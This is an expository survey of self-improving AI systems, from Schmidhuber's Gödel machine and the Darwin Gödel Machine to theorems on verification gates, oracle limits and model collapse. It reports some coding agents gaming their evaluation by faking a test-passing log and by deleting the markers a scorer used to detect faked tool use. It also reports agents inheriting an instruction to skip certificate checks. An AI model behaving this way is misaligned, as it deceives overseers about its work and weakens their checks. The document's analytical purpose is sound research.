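In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a machine that rewrites its own software only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. It starts with two programs that share its computing time. A problem solver acts in the environment and receives rewards, while a proof searcher looks for useful changes to the software.

In the standard case, the machine's utility at step *t* is the total reward it expects over the rest of its life:

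u = E[r(*t*) + r(*t* + 1) + … + r(*T*)],

where r(*t*) is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, the rewards, whatever it may assume about the environment, and its own initial code. By the recursion theorem, a program can contain a full description of itself, so the last item causes no circularity.

A rewrite happens as follows:

1. The proof searcher writes a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite, and tries to build a proof about it.
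2. The proof has to end in a *target theorem*, which has the form u(switch at step *t*₁) > u(do not switch at step *t*₁).
3. If the searcher finds such a proof before step *t*₁, the machine runs switchprog at that step. Switchprog may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

A target theorem only compares two utilities, so the machine doesn't have to calculate either of them. It may be easy to prove, for example, that making one subroutine twice as fast will save more than the few steps needed to make the change. Changes that take much longer can also qualify. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves its total utility will be higher if it spends 10 years building faster hardware.

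The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement leads to higher utility as measured by the current one. It therefore can't switch to a function that gives huge rewards for nothing.

A rewrite that keeps a proof searcher is harder to justify, because its value depends on the changes the new version will make later. The Löbian obstacle prevents the machine from concluding that those changes will be good merely because they will have been proved good from its axioms. Justifying the rewrite requires a more specific argument about what the new version will do.

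### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" if its axioms are consistent. Here the phrase means only that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof depends on how the utility of not switching is defined. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may make a better change later, so this utility includes the value of that later change. Suppose the machine's utility would be 50 if it never changed and 60 if it switched to program A. If its current searcher would soon find a program B that raises the total to 80, not switching to A has a utility of 80. The target theorem for A is then false, so a machine with correct axioms can't prove it.

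The machine can adopt a rewrite even though a better one exists, if its present searcher would never find the better one. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would otherwise find. It doesn't show that the new program is the best possible, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

The argument also needs a stronger assumption than consistency. A machine whose theory is consistent but not sound might prove a false target theorem and make itself worse. The axioms have to describe the machine's utility correctly, which includes describing its environment correctly.

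Finding the first proof could take an extremely long time. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and longer programs get a smaller share of the search time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 1/10²⁰. Even if that program could produce the proof in one second, the search would take about three trillion years. Schmidhuber points out that this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. He also notes that the machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it still has to find the first replacement with the slow one.

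### When no further improvement is provable

A machine that finds no more target theorems keeps its present software and goes on searching. There may be no better program, the axioms may be too weak to prove that a program is better, or the proof may be too long for the machine to find in its remaining lifetime. The machine usually can't distinguish these cases, because the next proof it tries might succeed.

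In some environments, the machine ends the search itself. If pressing a lever forever earns it the most reward, it may prove that it should delete the proof searcher and spend all its time on the lever, after which it can't improve again.

Schmidhuber also describes a version that replaces > with ≥ in the target theorem, so that the machine makes any change it can prove harmless. Such a machine might switch back and forth between two equally good programs forever, without any gain.

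The machine can also rewrite its axioms, for example by adding theorems it has already proved. This shortens later proofs but, unlike adding Con(T), makes no new statements provable. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that the machine remains limited to what follows from its initial axioms.

That is true of a machine cut off from the world, but Schmidhuber's machine can also turn what it observes in its own memory, including inputs from outside, into theorems without proving them. In one of his examples, an agent's fridge is empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should leave at once, before it has worked out the best route. It could not have derived from its initial axioms alone that the fridge was empty.

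### Tests in place of proofs

Schmidhuber had already used results to decide which changes a learning system should keep. His success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, let a system modify itself freely and then undid any modification that had not led to faster reward.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took a similar approach with coding agents. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For instance, an extra tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

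A coding agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The experiment began with one simple agent, which could run commands and edit files, and kept an archive of agents. Each of the 80 rounds went as follows:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. High scores and few children make an agent more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
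2. Show the parent the records of its own test results. It proposes a new feature and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
3. Test the child on programming tasks. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child doesn't have to score higher than its parent to enter the archive. In one run, the best agent's ancestry included two drops in score, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected some of the ancestors that led to it.

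The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the researchers used the original agent to make every modification, the gains soon faded. Results were also worse when they kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive.

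Zhang and colleagues developed the new scaffold on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also helped other models. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

These 2025 results apply only to scaffolds. The language model's weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an AI system can design a better model, and every child was limited by the model inside it. Ren and colleagues observe that changes to a scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model.

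The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how well either the first or the last agent writes code. But both agents used the same model, so its exposure to the problems can't by itself explain the gap between their scores.

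Some agents also raised their scores by cheating. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The agent later took the log as real. The developers then asked the system to fix this problem and scored agents on how rarely they faked the use of a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect fakes.

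### Systems that change how they improve

Later systems can change more of the improvement process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe two more successors. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how good an agent's line of descendants will be, so an agent that scores poorly can still count as a promising parent. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. Both rely on estimates and tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

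A bad test can do lasting damage in a system that designs its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents. Some test tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally refuses to trust. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

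### A gate that always gives an answer

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic procedure could accept all the good successors and none of the bad ones. They define a *gate* as a program V that takes the code numbers of a parent *p* and a proposed child *q*, always halts, and either accepts or rejects *q*. Test suites are gates, as are AI reviewers that have to give a verdict.

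Moser and colleagues compare the gate's verdicts with a *true score* J, which may be impossible to compute. Their simplest example is

J(*p*) = 1 if program *p*, run on input 0, stops and outputs 1,

J(*p*) = 0 otherwise.

The child is an improvement if J(*q*) > J(*p*). A gate is *sound* if every child it accepts is an improvement, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Soundness here is a property of the gate's decisions, unlike the soundness of a theory, which concerns its theorems.

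Their Theorem 1 is that no gate is both sound and complete. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that J(*p*) = 0. For any gate V, let *q* be this program:

1. Let *q* be my own code number.
2. Run V on *p* and *q*.
3. If V accepts, output 0. If V rejects, output 1.

The recursion theorem guarantees that *q* exists, and *q* always stops because V does. If V accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

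The same proof works for many other scores, as long as the score depends only on a program's outputs and two programs have different scores. The child then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it. The average reward an agent earns in a simulated environment can be such a score. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a score that rewards speed, because two programs with the same outputs may run at different speeds, but such a score may be just as hard to compute.

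### Rice's theorem and its reach

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs use only classical methods and that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide for every program whether it has such a property. If the parent is fixed and scores 0, "*q* is an improvement on *p*" is such a property. The proof by Moser and colleagues adds a specific child that defeats the gate by running it.

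Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as sufficiently good performance across a specified distribution of tasks. He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide for every agent whether it meets this definition. He concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying that its successor is generally intelligent.

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding how programs behave, but a system may still be able to certify the one successor it plans to build, just as particular programs can be proved to halt. The theorem is also about all programs, so it doesn't automatically apply to a restricted class such as Majumdar's agents, which have limited time and computing power. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about the Gödel machine, arguing that Rice's theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs,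 while a typical machine has to deal with only a limited number of events in its life.

Theorem 1 has the same limitation, because it only rules out a gate that is right about every candidate. A parent could consider only candidates in which every loop repeats a number of times fixed before it starts. These programs always stop, so a gate can compute J exactly by running them. The child *q* from the proof isn't in this class, because it would have to contain the gate, which can run every program in the class, and no program in the class can do that.

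### Sound gates that miss improvements

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate accepts *q* only if the proposal comes with a proof, in a fixed sound theory, that *q* improves on *p*. It always halts, because checking a given proof always finishes. Moser and colleagues regard the Gödel machine as the standard example.

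Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let *q* be a program that outputs 1. It improves on *p* exactly when *p* never outputs 1 on input 0.
2. No program can list all the parents *p* for which this is true. With such a list, one could decide whether any given program outputs 1, by running the program and watching the list at the same time.
3. A program can list all the parents for which the theory has a proof. So for some parents, *q* is an improvement but no proof exists.
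4. If there were only finitely many of these parents, one could add them to the program's list by hand, which would contradict step 2.

With this score, the only difficulty is proving that the parent never outputs 1, which the theory can't always do. If a child outputs 1, running it is enough to prove that it does. If the parent's score is provably 0, every improving child can be accepted, as long as someone supplies the proof.

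Rejecting some improvements may also do very little harm. The parent in the proof of Theorem 1 always outputs 0. Suppose its gate accepts only one child, the program that outputs 1 and stops. This gate never wrongly approves a child of that parent, and it lets the parent reach the highest score in one step. It rejects infinitely many other programs that output 1, including *q*, but none of them would have scored higher.

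### Searching, chance and secrecy

A parent needs only one good child, so it doesn't have to judge every possible one. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*, a program that always halts and takes as input the parent and the code of a program that generates proposals. If the generator produces an improvement, the searcher has to pick one. Otherwise it may answer that it found none. Their Theorem 2 states that no searcher succeeds with every generator.

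The proof uses a generator whose first proposal is a child *q* that runs the searcher on this same generator. All the other proposals are copies of the parent, which outputs 0. If the searcher picks *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement. Otherwise *q* outputs 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement available. Rice's theorem alone doesn't give this result, because a searcher only has to find one good program, not classify them all.

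The searcher must choose from the proposals it receives. Otherwise it could ignore them and return the simple program that outputs 1.

Randomness doesn't help the gate. Suppose a randomised gate accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and each other child with probability at most 1/3. If it halts for every possible sequence of coin tosses, it can use only finitely many sequences on any given pair. A deterministic program could run the gate on each of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the child if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

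Keeping the gate's code secret makes *q* harder to write, but the gate would still be wrong about *q*. A system that proposes many children may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones. This is a more realistic danger than the exact program in the proof, because a proposer has no reason to write that program unless it is trying to defeat the gate.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program. They also don't show how reliable the person would be.

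### Limits on running time and proposals

Developers set a time limit for running each candidate and try a certain number of candidates. Theorem 3 shows what a search with these limits achieves. Let J_T be the *bounded score*, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0 within *T* steps and 0 otherwise. The searcher looks at the first *B* proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It runs the parent and each remaining proposal for at most *T* steps, and returns the first proposal whose bounded score is higher than the parent's.

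This searcher always halts and returns only improvements in the bounded score. If none of the first *B* proposals takes too long to generate and at least one is an improvement, the searcher finds one.

The self-referential child no longer causes trouble, because it runs out of time and scores 0. Suppose *T* is 1,000 steps. A child that ran the whole search inside itself would need more than 1,000 steps, because the search includes running that child for up to 1,000 steps. The limits *T* and *B* can differ between searches, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts.

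Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment. They assume finitely many actions, observations and steps, a limit on the agent's computation at each step, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. A program can then calculate an agent's expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. This may still be infeasible in practice, since 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps give up to 10²⁰ histories.

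The guarantee covers only the bounded score. A child that reaches the right answer after 1,001 steps counts as a failure.

### A test score that rises while the true score falls

With a single task, a time limit can't make the true score fall, because a child that outputs 1 within the limit has a true score of 1, the maximum. But for several tasks, Moser and colleagues construct a chain in which every accepted child is worse than its parent.

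There are *n* = 2*k* tasks. The true score is the number of tasks on which a program eventually outputs 1, and the bounded score counts only those on which it does so within *T* steps. The chain has *k* + 1 programs, from *p*₀ to *p*ₖ, and the program *pᵢ* behaves as follows:

- On the first *i* tasks, it outputs 1 immediately.
- On the last *i* tasks, it outputs 0.
- On the tasks in between, it waits for *T* + 1 steps and then outputs 1.

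Its bounded score is therefore *i*, and its true score is *n* − *i*. With 10 tasks and a limit of 1,000 steps, the whole chain looks like this:

| Program | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
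| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version speeds up one answer and gets another wrong. A gate that is never wrong about the bounded score accepts all five updates, after which half of the originally correct answers are wrong. None of the programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

A longer test would reveal the loss. With a limit of 2,000 steps, the six programs would score 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with a larger limit from time to time. They do not say how fast the loss could grow if the proposing system adapted to the schedule.

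The loss in this example has a limit. An answer that is correct within 1,000 steps is also correct without a time limit, so the true score cannot be lower than the bounded score. The two scores are equal at *p*₅, and any further accepted update would have to bring the true score to at least 6.

A test that can pass wrong answers provides no such protection. The agents that faked a log or removed the scoring program's markers could have raised their scores without completing any task correctly. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Song and others in which the scores used to accept updates could rise while correctness, as measured by an outside check, fell.

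A gate that requires each update to raise the score also limits the length of a chain. On a fixed set of *n* tasks, the bounded score is a whole number between 0 and *n*, so the gate can accept at most *n* updates. In Theorem 1, the only scores are 0 and 1, so only one improvement is possible. To continue past this limit, a chain needs new tasks, a score that can keep rising, as in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ..., or a rule like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which accepts even children that score no higher than their parents.

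## What training on outside information adds

A chain of systems that receives nothing from outside is limited, because a single program can list everything its members will ever derive. Outside data can take a chain past this limit, but the benefit depends on what the data contribute. They might let a system solve a problem that no program can solve alone, or they might only identify which of several easy programs it needs, or save it some time. *The Computational Boundary of Inference* (Lu, 2026) uses the theory of oracles to separate these cases.

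### Tasks that a system can solve with a given resource

Lu treats a task as a set of numbers. A system solves the task if it correctly determines, for every number, whether the number is in the set. Let A be a resource that answers such questions about one fixed set. Then C(A) is the class of all tasks that some program can solve with access to A.

If a program can compute A's answers, consulting A adds nothing, and C(A) contains exactly the computable tasks, such as recognising prime numbers. If A answers the halting problem, C(A) is larger because it also contains that problem.

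A system can't leave C(A) by revising itself. Lu's theorem allows everything in the system to change: the solver that answers questions, the trainer that produces new solvers, the evaluator that judges them, and the improver that redesigns the other parts. The only condition is that a program with access to A could carry out each change. Suppose that such a system solves a task. Then the following program solves it too:

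1. Start with the text of the whole system as it was before any revision.
2. Given a question, run the system from that text, with access to A, and carry out every revision it makes.
3. When the system answers the question, return its answer.

The task was therefore in C(A) from the start. Improving the improver, or whatever improves the improver, doesn't change this, because the program carries out those revisions too. The theorem covers a Gödel machine that rewrites its own proof searcher, as long as its environment supplies nothing from outside C(A).

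This limit is weak in practice. Even without a useful oracle, C(A) contains every task that any computer program could solve exactly, so a system could improve enormously for centuries without leaving C(A).

### Why a finite training file is not enough

Training produces a finite file, and a program can contain any finite file. So if a trained system can consult only A, the tasks it solves are in C(A), wherever its training data came from. For example, if the file holds correct answers to the halting problem for a billion programs, the system can look up those answers, but it has only its ordinary methods for all other programs.

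An earlier version of Lu's paper described training as the main way outside guidance becomes part of a stronger successor. The later version adds the result about finite files and concludes that training on finite data doesn't by itself enlarge the class.

By contrast, a single true sentence about notations can raise an agent's Alexander level without changing the class of tasks the agent can solve.

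To enlarge the class, a system needs continuing access to an oracle E outside C(A). It can then solve E by passing every question to the oracle, without changing its own code. If it loses the connection, it keeps only the finitely many answers it has stored.

A chain could receive such an oracle one bit per generation. Suppose that generation *n* learns from outside whether program *n* halts, and passes the answer on to its descendants. Each generation has only finitely many answers, so it stays within the class of computable tasks. But no program could generate the whole chain, because that program would solve the halting problem. The ordinal ceiling on closed chains therefore doesn't apply.

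### Answers that may still change

A system with no oracle can eventually give correct answers for some tasks outside its class if it is allowed to revise its answers. For example, it can answer "no" when asked whether a program halts, then run the program and switch to "yes" if the program stops. It revises each answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct. The limit-recursive sequences in Łełyk and Walsh's work allow the same kind of revision.

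However, a "no" may not be final. Lu shows that if a program could always tell when to accept the current answer, the task would already be in C(A). A rule such as "stop when the answer hasn't changed for a week" is itself a program, so it can't work for every question about halting.

### A solvable task with an answer missing

For many tasks within the class, a learner lacks information about which program to use. In Lu's example, the learner has to find a hidden rule about the numbers from 0 to 7, written with three binary digits. Each possible rule uses a particular set of these digits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight such rules, and a very short program can compute any of them. A teacher will apply the hidden rule to any number the learner asks about.

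Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the answer is 0 each time. Two rules are still possible:

| Number | Binary digits | Rule that looks at no digits | Rule that looks at all three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 0 | 1 |

The question about 6 was redundant because the learner could have worked out the answer from the answers for 3 and 5. Adding 3 (011) and 5 (101) digit by digit, without carrying, gives 6 (110), so every rule outputs 1 for 6 if its outputs for 3 and 5 differ, and 0 if they are the same.

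If it asks about 1 instead of 6, only one rule remains. The answer for 1 shows whether the rule depends on the last digit. Given that, the answer for 3 shows whether it depends on the middle digit, and the answer for 5 shows whether it depends on the first.

Thinking longer about the answers for 3, 5 and 6 wouldn't help, and neither would a halting oracle. The missing fact has to come from outside, as it does for the monitors that Li and colleagues studied. Lu gives another example, in which a system needs to know which of two goals a person has privately chosen. The system can't work out the choice, but after one truthful message reveals it, it can act on the goal without further help.

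A learner that revises itself may still do better here because it may learn to ask better questions. For example, a new version that asks about 1 instead of 6 finds the rule with the same number of questions.

### When a system can do without its teacher

Lu generalises the example into a theorem about when a learner can safely do without its teacher. A fixed program turns every input into a list of *d* bits, called its *features*, which were the three digits in the example. The hidden rule is again whether an odd number of certain features are 1.

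The learner can work out the answer for a new input exactly when the input's feature list is a digit-by-digit sum of lists it has already asked about. Otherwise, two of the remaining rules disagree about that input. The learner is therefore guaranteed to make no errors after the teacher leaves exactly when every feature list that can occur is such a sum.

If *r* is the smallest number of lists that generate all the others, *r* well-chosen questions are enough. In general the learner needs at least that many, because there are 2ʳ rules, any two of which give different answers on some input, and a question with two possible answers isn't guaranteed to eliminate more than half of them.

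The questions can come from an unreliable source. A language model could suggest them while a simple program replaces each redundant one with a useful question from a prepared list. The learner then finishes after *r* questions, however poor the suggestions are. But this guarantee holds only if the hidden rule is one of the rules under consideration, the teacher never makes a mistake, and the learner knows which feature lists can occur.

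Lu proves that no program can work out this last piece of knowledge from the code of an arbitrary feature program. A case with a single feature shows why. For any program *p*, we can define the feature of input *t* as 1 if *p* stops at exactly step *t*, and 0 otherwise. The two possible rules are to always output 0 or to output the feature.

If *p* never stops, the feature is always 0, the rules agree on every input, and the learner doesn't need a teacher. If *p* stops at step 900, the rules disagree on input 900, and the learner has to ask the teacher. So deciding whether the learner can do without the teacher amounts to deciding whether *p* halts. A cautious learner could assume that the feature might be 1 for some input, but if *p* never stops, it would keep its teacher forever unnecessarily.

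Like the halting theorem, this result rules out only a general method. A designer can avoid the problem by choosing features that are easy to understand, such as the digits of the input.

### An experiment on stopping too early

Lu also measured how often simpler stopping rules remove the teacher too soon. Each task had 8, 12 or 16 features and a randomly chosen hidden rule. Most inputs came from a common group, and a learner that knew all the answers for this group would still have four possible hidden rules left. The other inputs came from the full range. A learner kept its teacher if it hadn't met its stopping condition after four training answers per feature.

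The table gives the results of 600 tasks in which one input in ten came from the full range. A removal counts as bad if the learner's true error rate was above 2%.

| When the learner removes the teacher | Teacher removed | Bad removals | Answers used, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one answer per feature | 100% | 65.3% | 12 |
| After two answers per feature | 100% | 33.8% | 24 |
| When its predictions stop changing | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 |
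| After no errors on 252 fresh test inputs | 88.0% | 0% | 1,033 |
| When randomly drawn questions have settled the rule | 76.0% | 0% | 29 |
| After a prepared list of questions that settles the rule | 100% | 0% | 12 |

On average, waiting for predictions to stop changing was hardly better than stopping after a fixed 24 answers. A learner that has mastered the common group may stop changing its predictions while still getting half of the remaining inputs wrong, which gives an error rate of 5%.

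The test on fresh inputs avoided bad removals but used far more answers. A learner with an error rate above 2% has less than a 1% chance of getting all 252 random inputs right. The test can run at most eight times, so the total chance of a bad removal stays below 5%. The guarantee only limits the error rate, so the learner may still be wrong about some inputs.

The difference shows when inputs from the full range are rarer. When they make up one in a hundred inputs, a learner that gets half of them wrong has an error rate of only 0.5%, and the test on fresh inputs removed the teacher in 90.7% of trials. Random questions settled the rule in time in only 4.8% of trials, because the necessary inputs seldom came up. The prepared list still worked every time, without errors.

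These tasks were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which favours the prepared list. The teachers never made mistakes, the experiment involved no language model, and Lu's runs took less than six seconds in total on an ordinary computer. The results don't show how often developers of large models stop collecting human feedback too early. Nobody has a list of questions that would settle what counts as good code, so developers have to rely on something closer to the test on fresh inputs. That test's guarantee covers only inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs.

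### Models trained on their predecessors' output

In a chain of language models, the teacher may disappear gradually, as each model produces more of the next one's training data. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, modelled this process in January. Let P be the distribution of outside data, such as text written by people, and let Qₜ be the distribution of what generation *t* produces. The next model trains on the mixture

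αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ,

where αₜ is the share of new outside data. Qₜ₊₁ is the distribution that best fits this mixture, among those the model can represent.

If the model can fit the mixture perfectly and αₜ is always 0.1, every generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap to P. After 20 generations, about 12% of the original gap is left. Zenil's concern is with chains in which αₜ shrinks towards zero, which he took to be what autonomous self-improvement requires. He predicted two kinds of decline:

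- **Loss of diversity.** Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output. If one output in a thousand is of some rare type, a sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. The next model may then never produce that type, and without outside data later generations can't recover it.
- **Drift.** Each round of training adds a small random error. Outside data pull the model back towards P, but without them the errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk.

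The January version concluded that decline is inevitable as the outside share tends to zero. In a revised version, Zenil drops this general claim. If each model fits its mixture perfectly, the fraction of the original gap that remains after *t* generations is

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, βₜ takes the same values, and the gap closes completely in the limit even though the share tends to zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink too fast to close the gap, and more than half of it always remains.

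With finite samples, the number of outside examples matters too. One schedule that Zenil shows to be sufficient uses 4 training examples in the first round, 2 of them from outside, then 9 with 3 from outside, then 16 with 4 from outside, and so on. In the 99th round, only 100 of the 10,000 examples are from outside. The model still approaches P because the number of outside examples keeps growing even as their share falls.

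### Replacing data and keeping it

Zenil's revised version also gives the exact rate at which diversity falls in a simple case where each model reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from its predecessor. Diversity here is the probability that two random outputs differ. On average, each generation multiplies it by 1 − 1/N. With samples of 1,000 outputs, half of the diversity is gone after about 700 generations.

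This calculation assumes that every new sample replaces the old one. Suppose instead that the chain starts with 1,000 outside examples and each generation adds 1,000 of its own outputs to the pool. The newest sample is then a smaller and smaller part of the data, so its random errors matter less. When the pool grows to *k* samples, expected diversity falls by a factor of only

1 − 1/(1,000*k*²).

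The product of these factors for *k* = 2, 3, 4 and so on is above 0.999. On average, the chain therefore loses less than 0.1% of its initial diversity however long it continues, even with no further outside examples.

Zenil reports that published studies fit this pattern, with evidence that keeping old data can prevent the degradation that occurs when synthetic data replace them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this degradation extends beyond simple mathematical models to realistic language models repeatedly trained on model output.

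### Where improvement comes from

Keeping old data prevents a loss, but it doesn't make the next model better than the last. A model that trains only to imitate its predecessor does best by becoming an exact copy of it, so improvement requires something that favours some outputs over others.

The rules of chess provide outside information to a program that plays against itself. The program can generate all its own games, but the rules determine who won. A proof checker does the same for mathematics, and running time does it for programs meant to be fast. Zenil's revised version accepts all three as ways for a system to improve with almost no human data. The outside information comes from the results of these checks, so the share of outside text in the training data doesn't measure it.

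An imperfect checker can be enough at first. Suppose each model learns to reproduce exactly those outputs of its predecessor that pass the check. At the start, 20% of the outputs are correct, and the checker accepts nine in ten of these. Another 79% contain ordinary errors, of which it accepts three in ten. The last 1% contain an error that the checker never notices. Over the generations, the outputs change as follows:

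| Generation | Correct outputs | Outputs with the unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 82% | 6% |
| 6 | 91% | 9% |
| 20 | 71% | 29% |
| 40 | 23% | 77% |

The checker first removes most of the ordinary errors, so the models improve quickly. But it accepts the unnoticed error slightly more often than correct work, and this advantage compounds while the proportion of outputs that pass the check rises in every generation. In this example, a few outside verdicts that caught the unnoticed error would prevent the collapse, if they led the checker to reject it from then on.

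In real training, performance can also rise and then collapse for other reasons. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, reports that the dynamics of optimisation can make a self-trained model worse even when nothing is wrong with the reward. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) examines when this decline becomes detectable in chained reinforcement learning, in which rewards for a model's outputs are used to adjust the model. It recommends stopping within the run if each training step gives a rich signal, and carrying lessons from one run to the next if the signal is weak. The paper also describes earlier work in which reasoning models that trained for a long time on their own most consistent answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed reply. So reliable verdicts remove one cause of decline but don't guarantee stable training.

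Without an outside checker, a model can judge its own answers, which can help if it is better at judging than at answering. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) use the difference between these two abilities to predict how training will progress and where it will level off. They also found that when outside data is limited, giving it to the model early or late makes little difference to the final result.

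*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models could overcome a shortage of good training data by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This is more promising than imitation because a real experiment can turn out differently from what the model predicted. A simulation provides independent information only to the extent that its designers built correct facts into it.

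The task is harder for a chain of systems that must also improve how it checks its results. Chess has fixed rules, but a system investigating an unfamiliar physical process must decide what to measure and which results to trust. Zenil argues that the more of this judgement the system takes over, the more it risks optimising for a faulty standard. His argument doesn't establish that such a system must fail, since its experimental results still come from outside the system.

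### Telling the gains apart

A benchmark can't show that a system has gained the ability to solve tasks outside the computable class, because any finite set of correct answers could also come from an ordinary program that stores them in a table. Lu proves more generally that no finite set of answers shows that their source is outside C(A). Establishing that would take a proof about the source. Failing a benchmark doesn't show that the task is uncomputable either, because another program might solve it.

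Finding the right solver within the class is a smaller gain, but it may matter more for a chain of successors. Each generation can face a new question that it can't settle by reasoning, such as how a material behaves or what a customer wants. A few bits of outside information may be enough to answer each one. The chain could need such bits forever, even if no generation ever solves an uncomputable task.

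A system can also solve the same tasks faster without receiving outside information. In one of Lu's examples, an agent uses a slow method that always works and stores the answers in a table. As the table grows, the agent can answer more questions immediately. Improvements to the software that trains AI models are also gains of this kind, although they may make it affordable to train a much better successor.

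When a learner has limited time, faster work can be hard to distinguish from new information. Zenil imagines a string of digits that contains a single 1 in a random position. If the string has 1,024 digits, it holds 10 bits of information about that position. A learner with time to read only half of the string gains 5.5 bits on average, while a learner fast enough to read it all gains 10. So a model that receives no new data can still gain information by doing more work on the data it has.

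Developers can be misled if they measure what a system has learned from a teacher by testing it with and without the teacher's help. In Lu's example, a system answers 40% of questions correctly by itself, and its teacher corrects half of its mistakes, raising its score to 70%. An unrelated improvement then raises the unaided score to 80% and the aided score to 90%. The teacher's help now adds 10 points instead of 30, as if the system had absorbed what the teacher knew, although it has learned nothing from the teacher.
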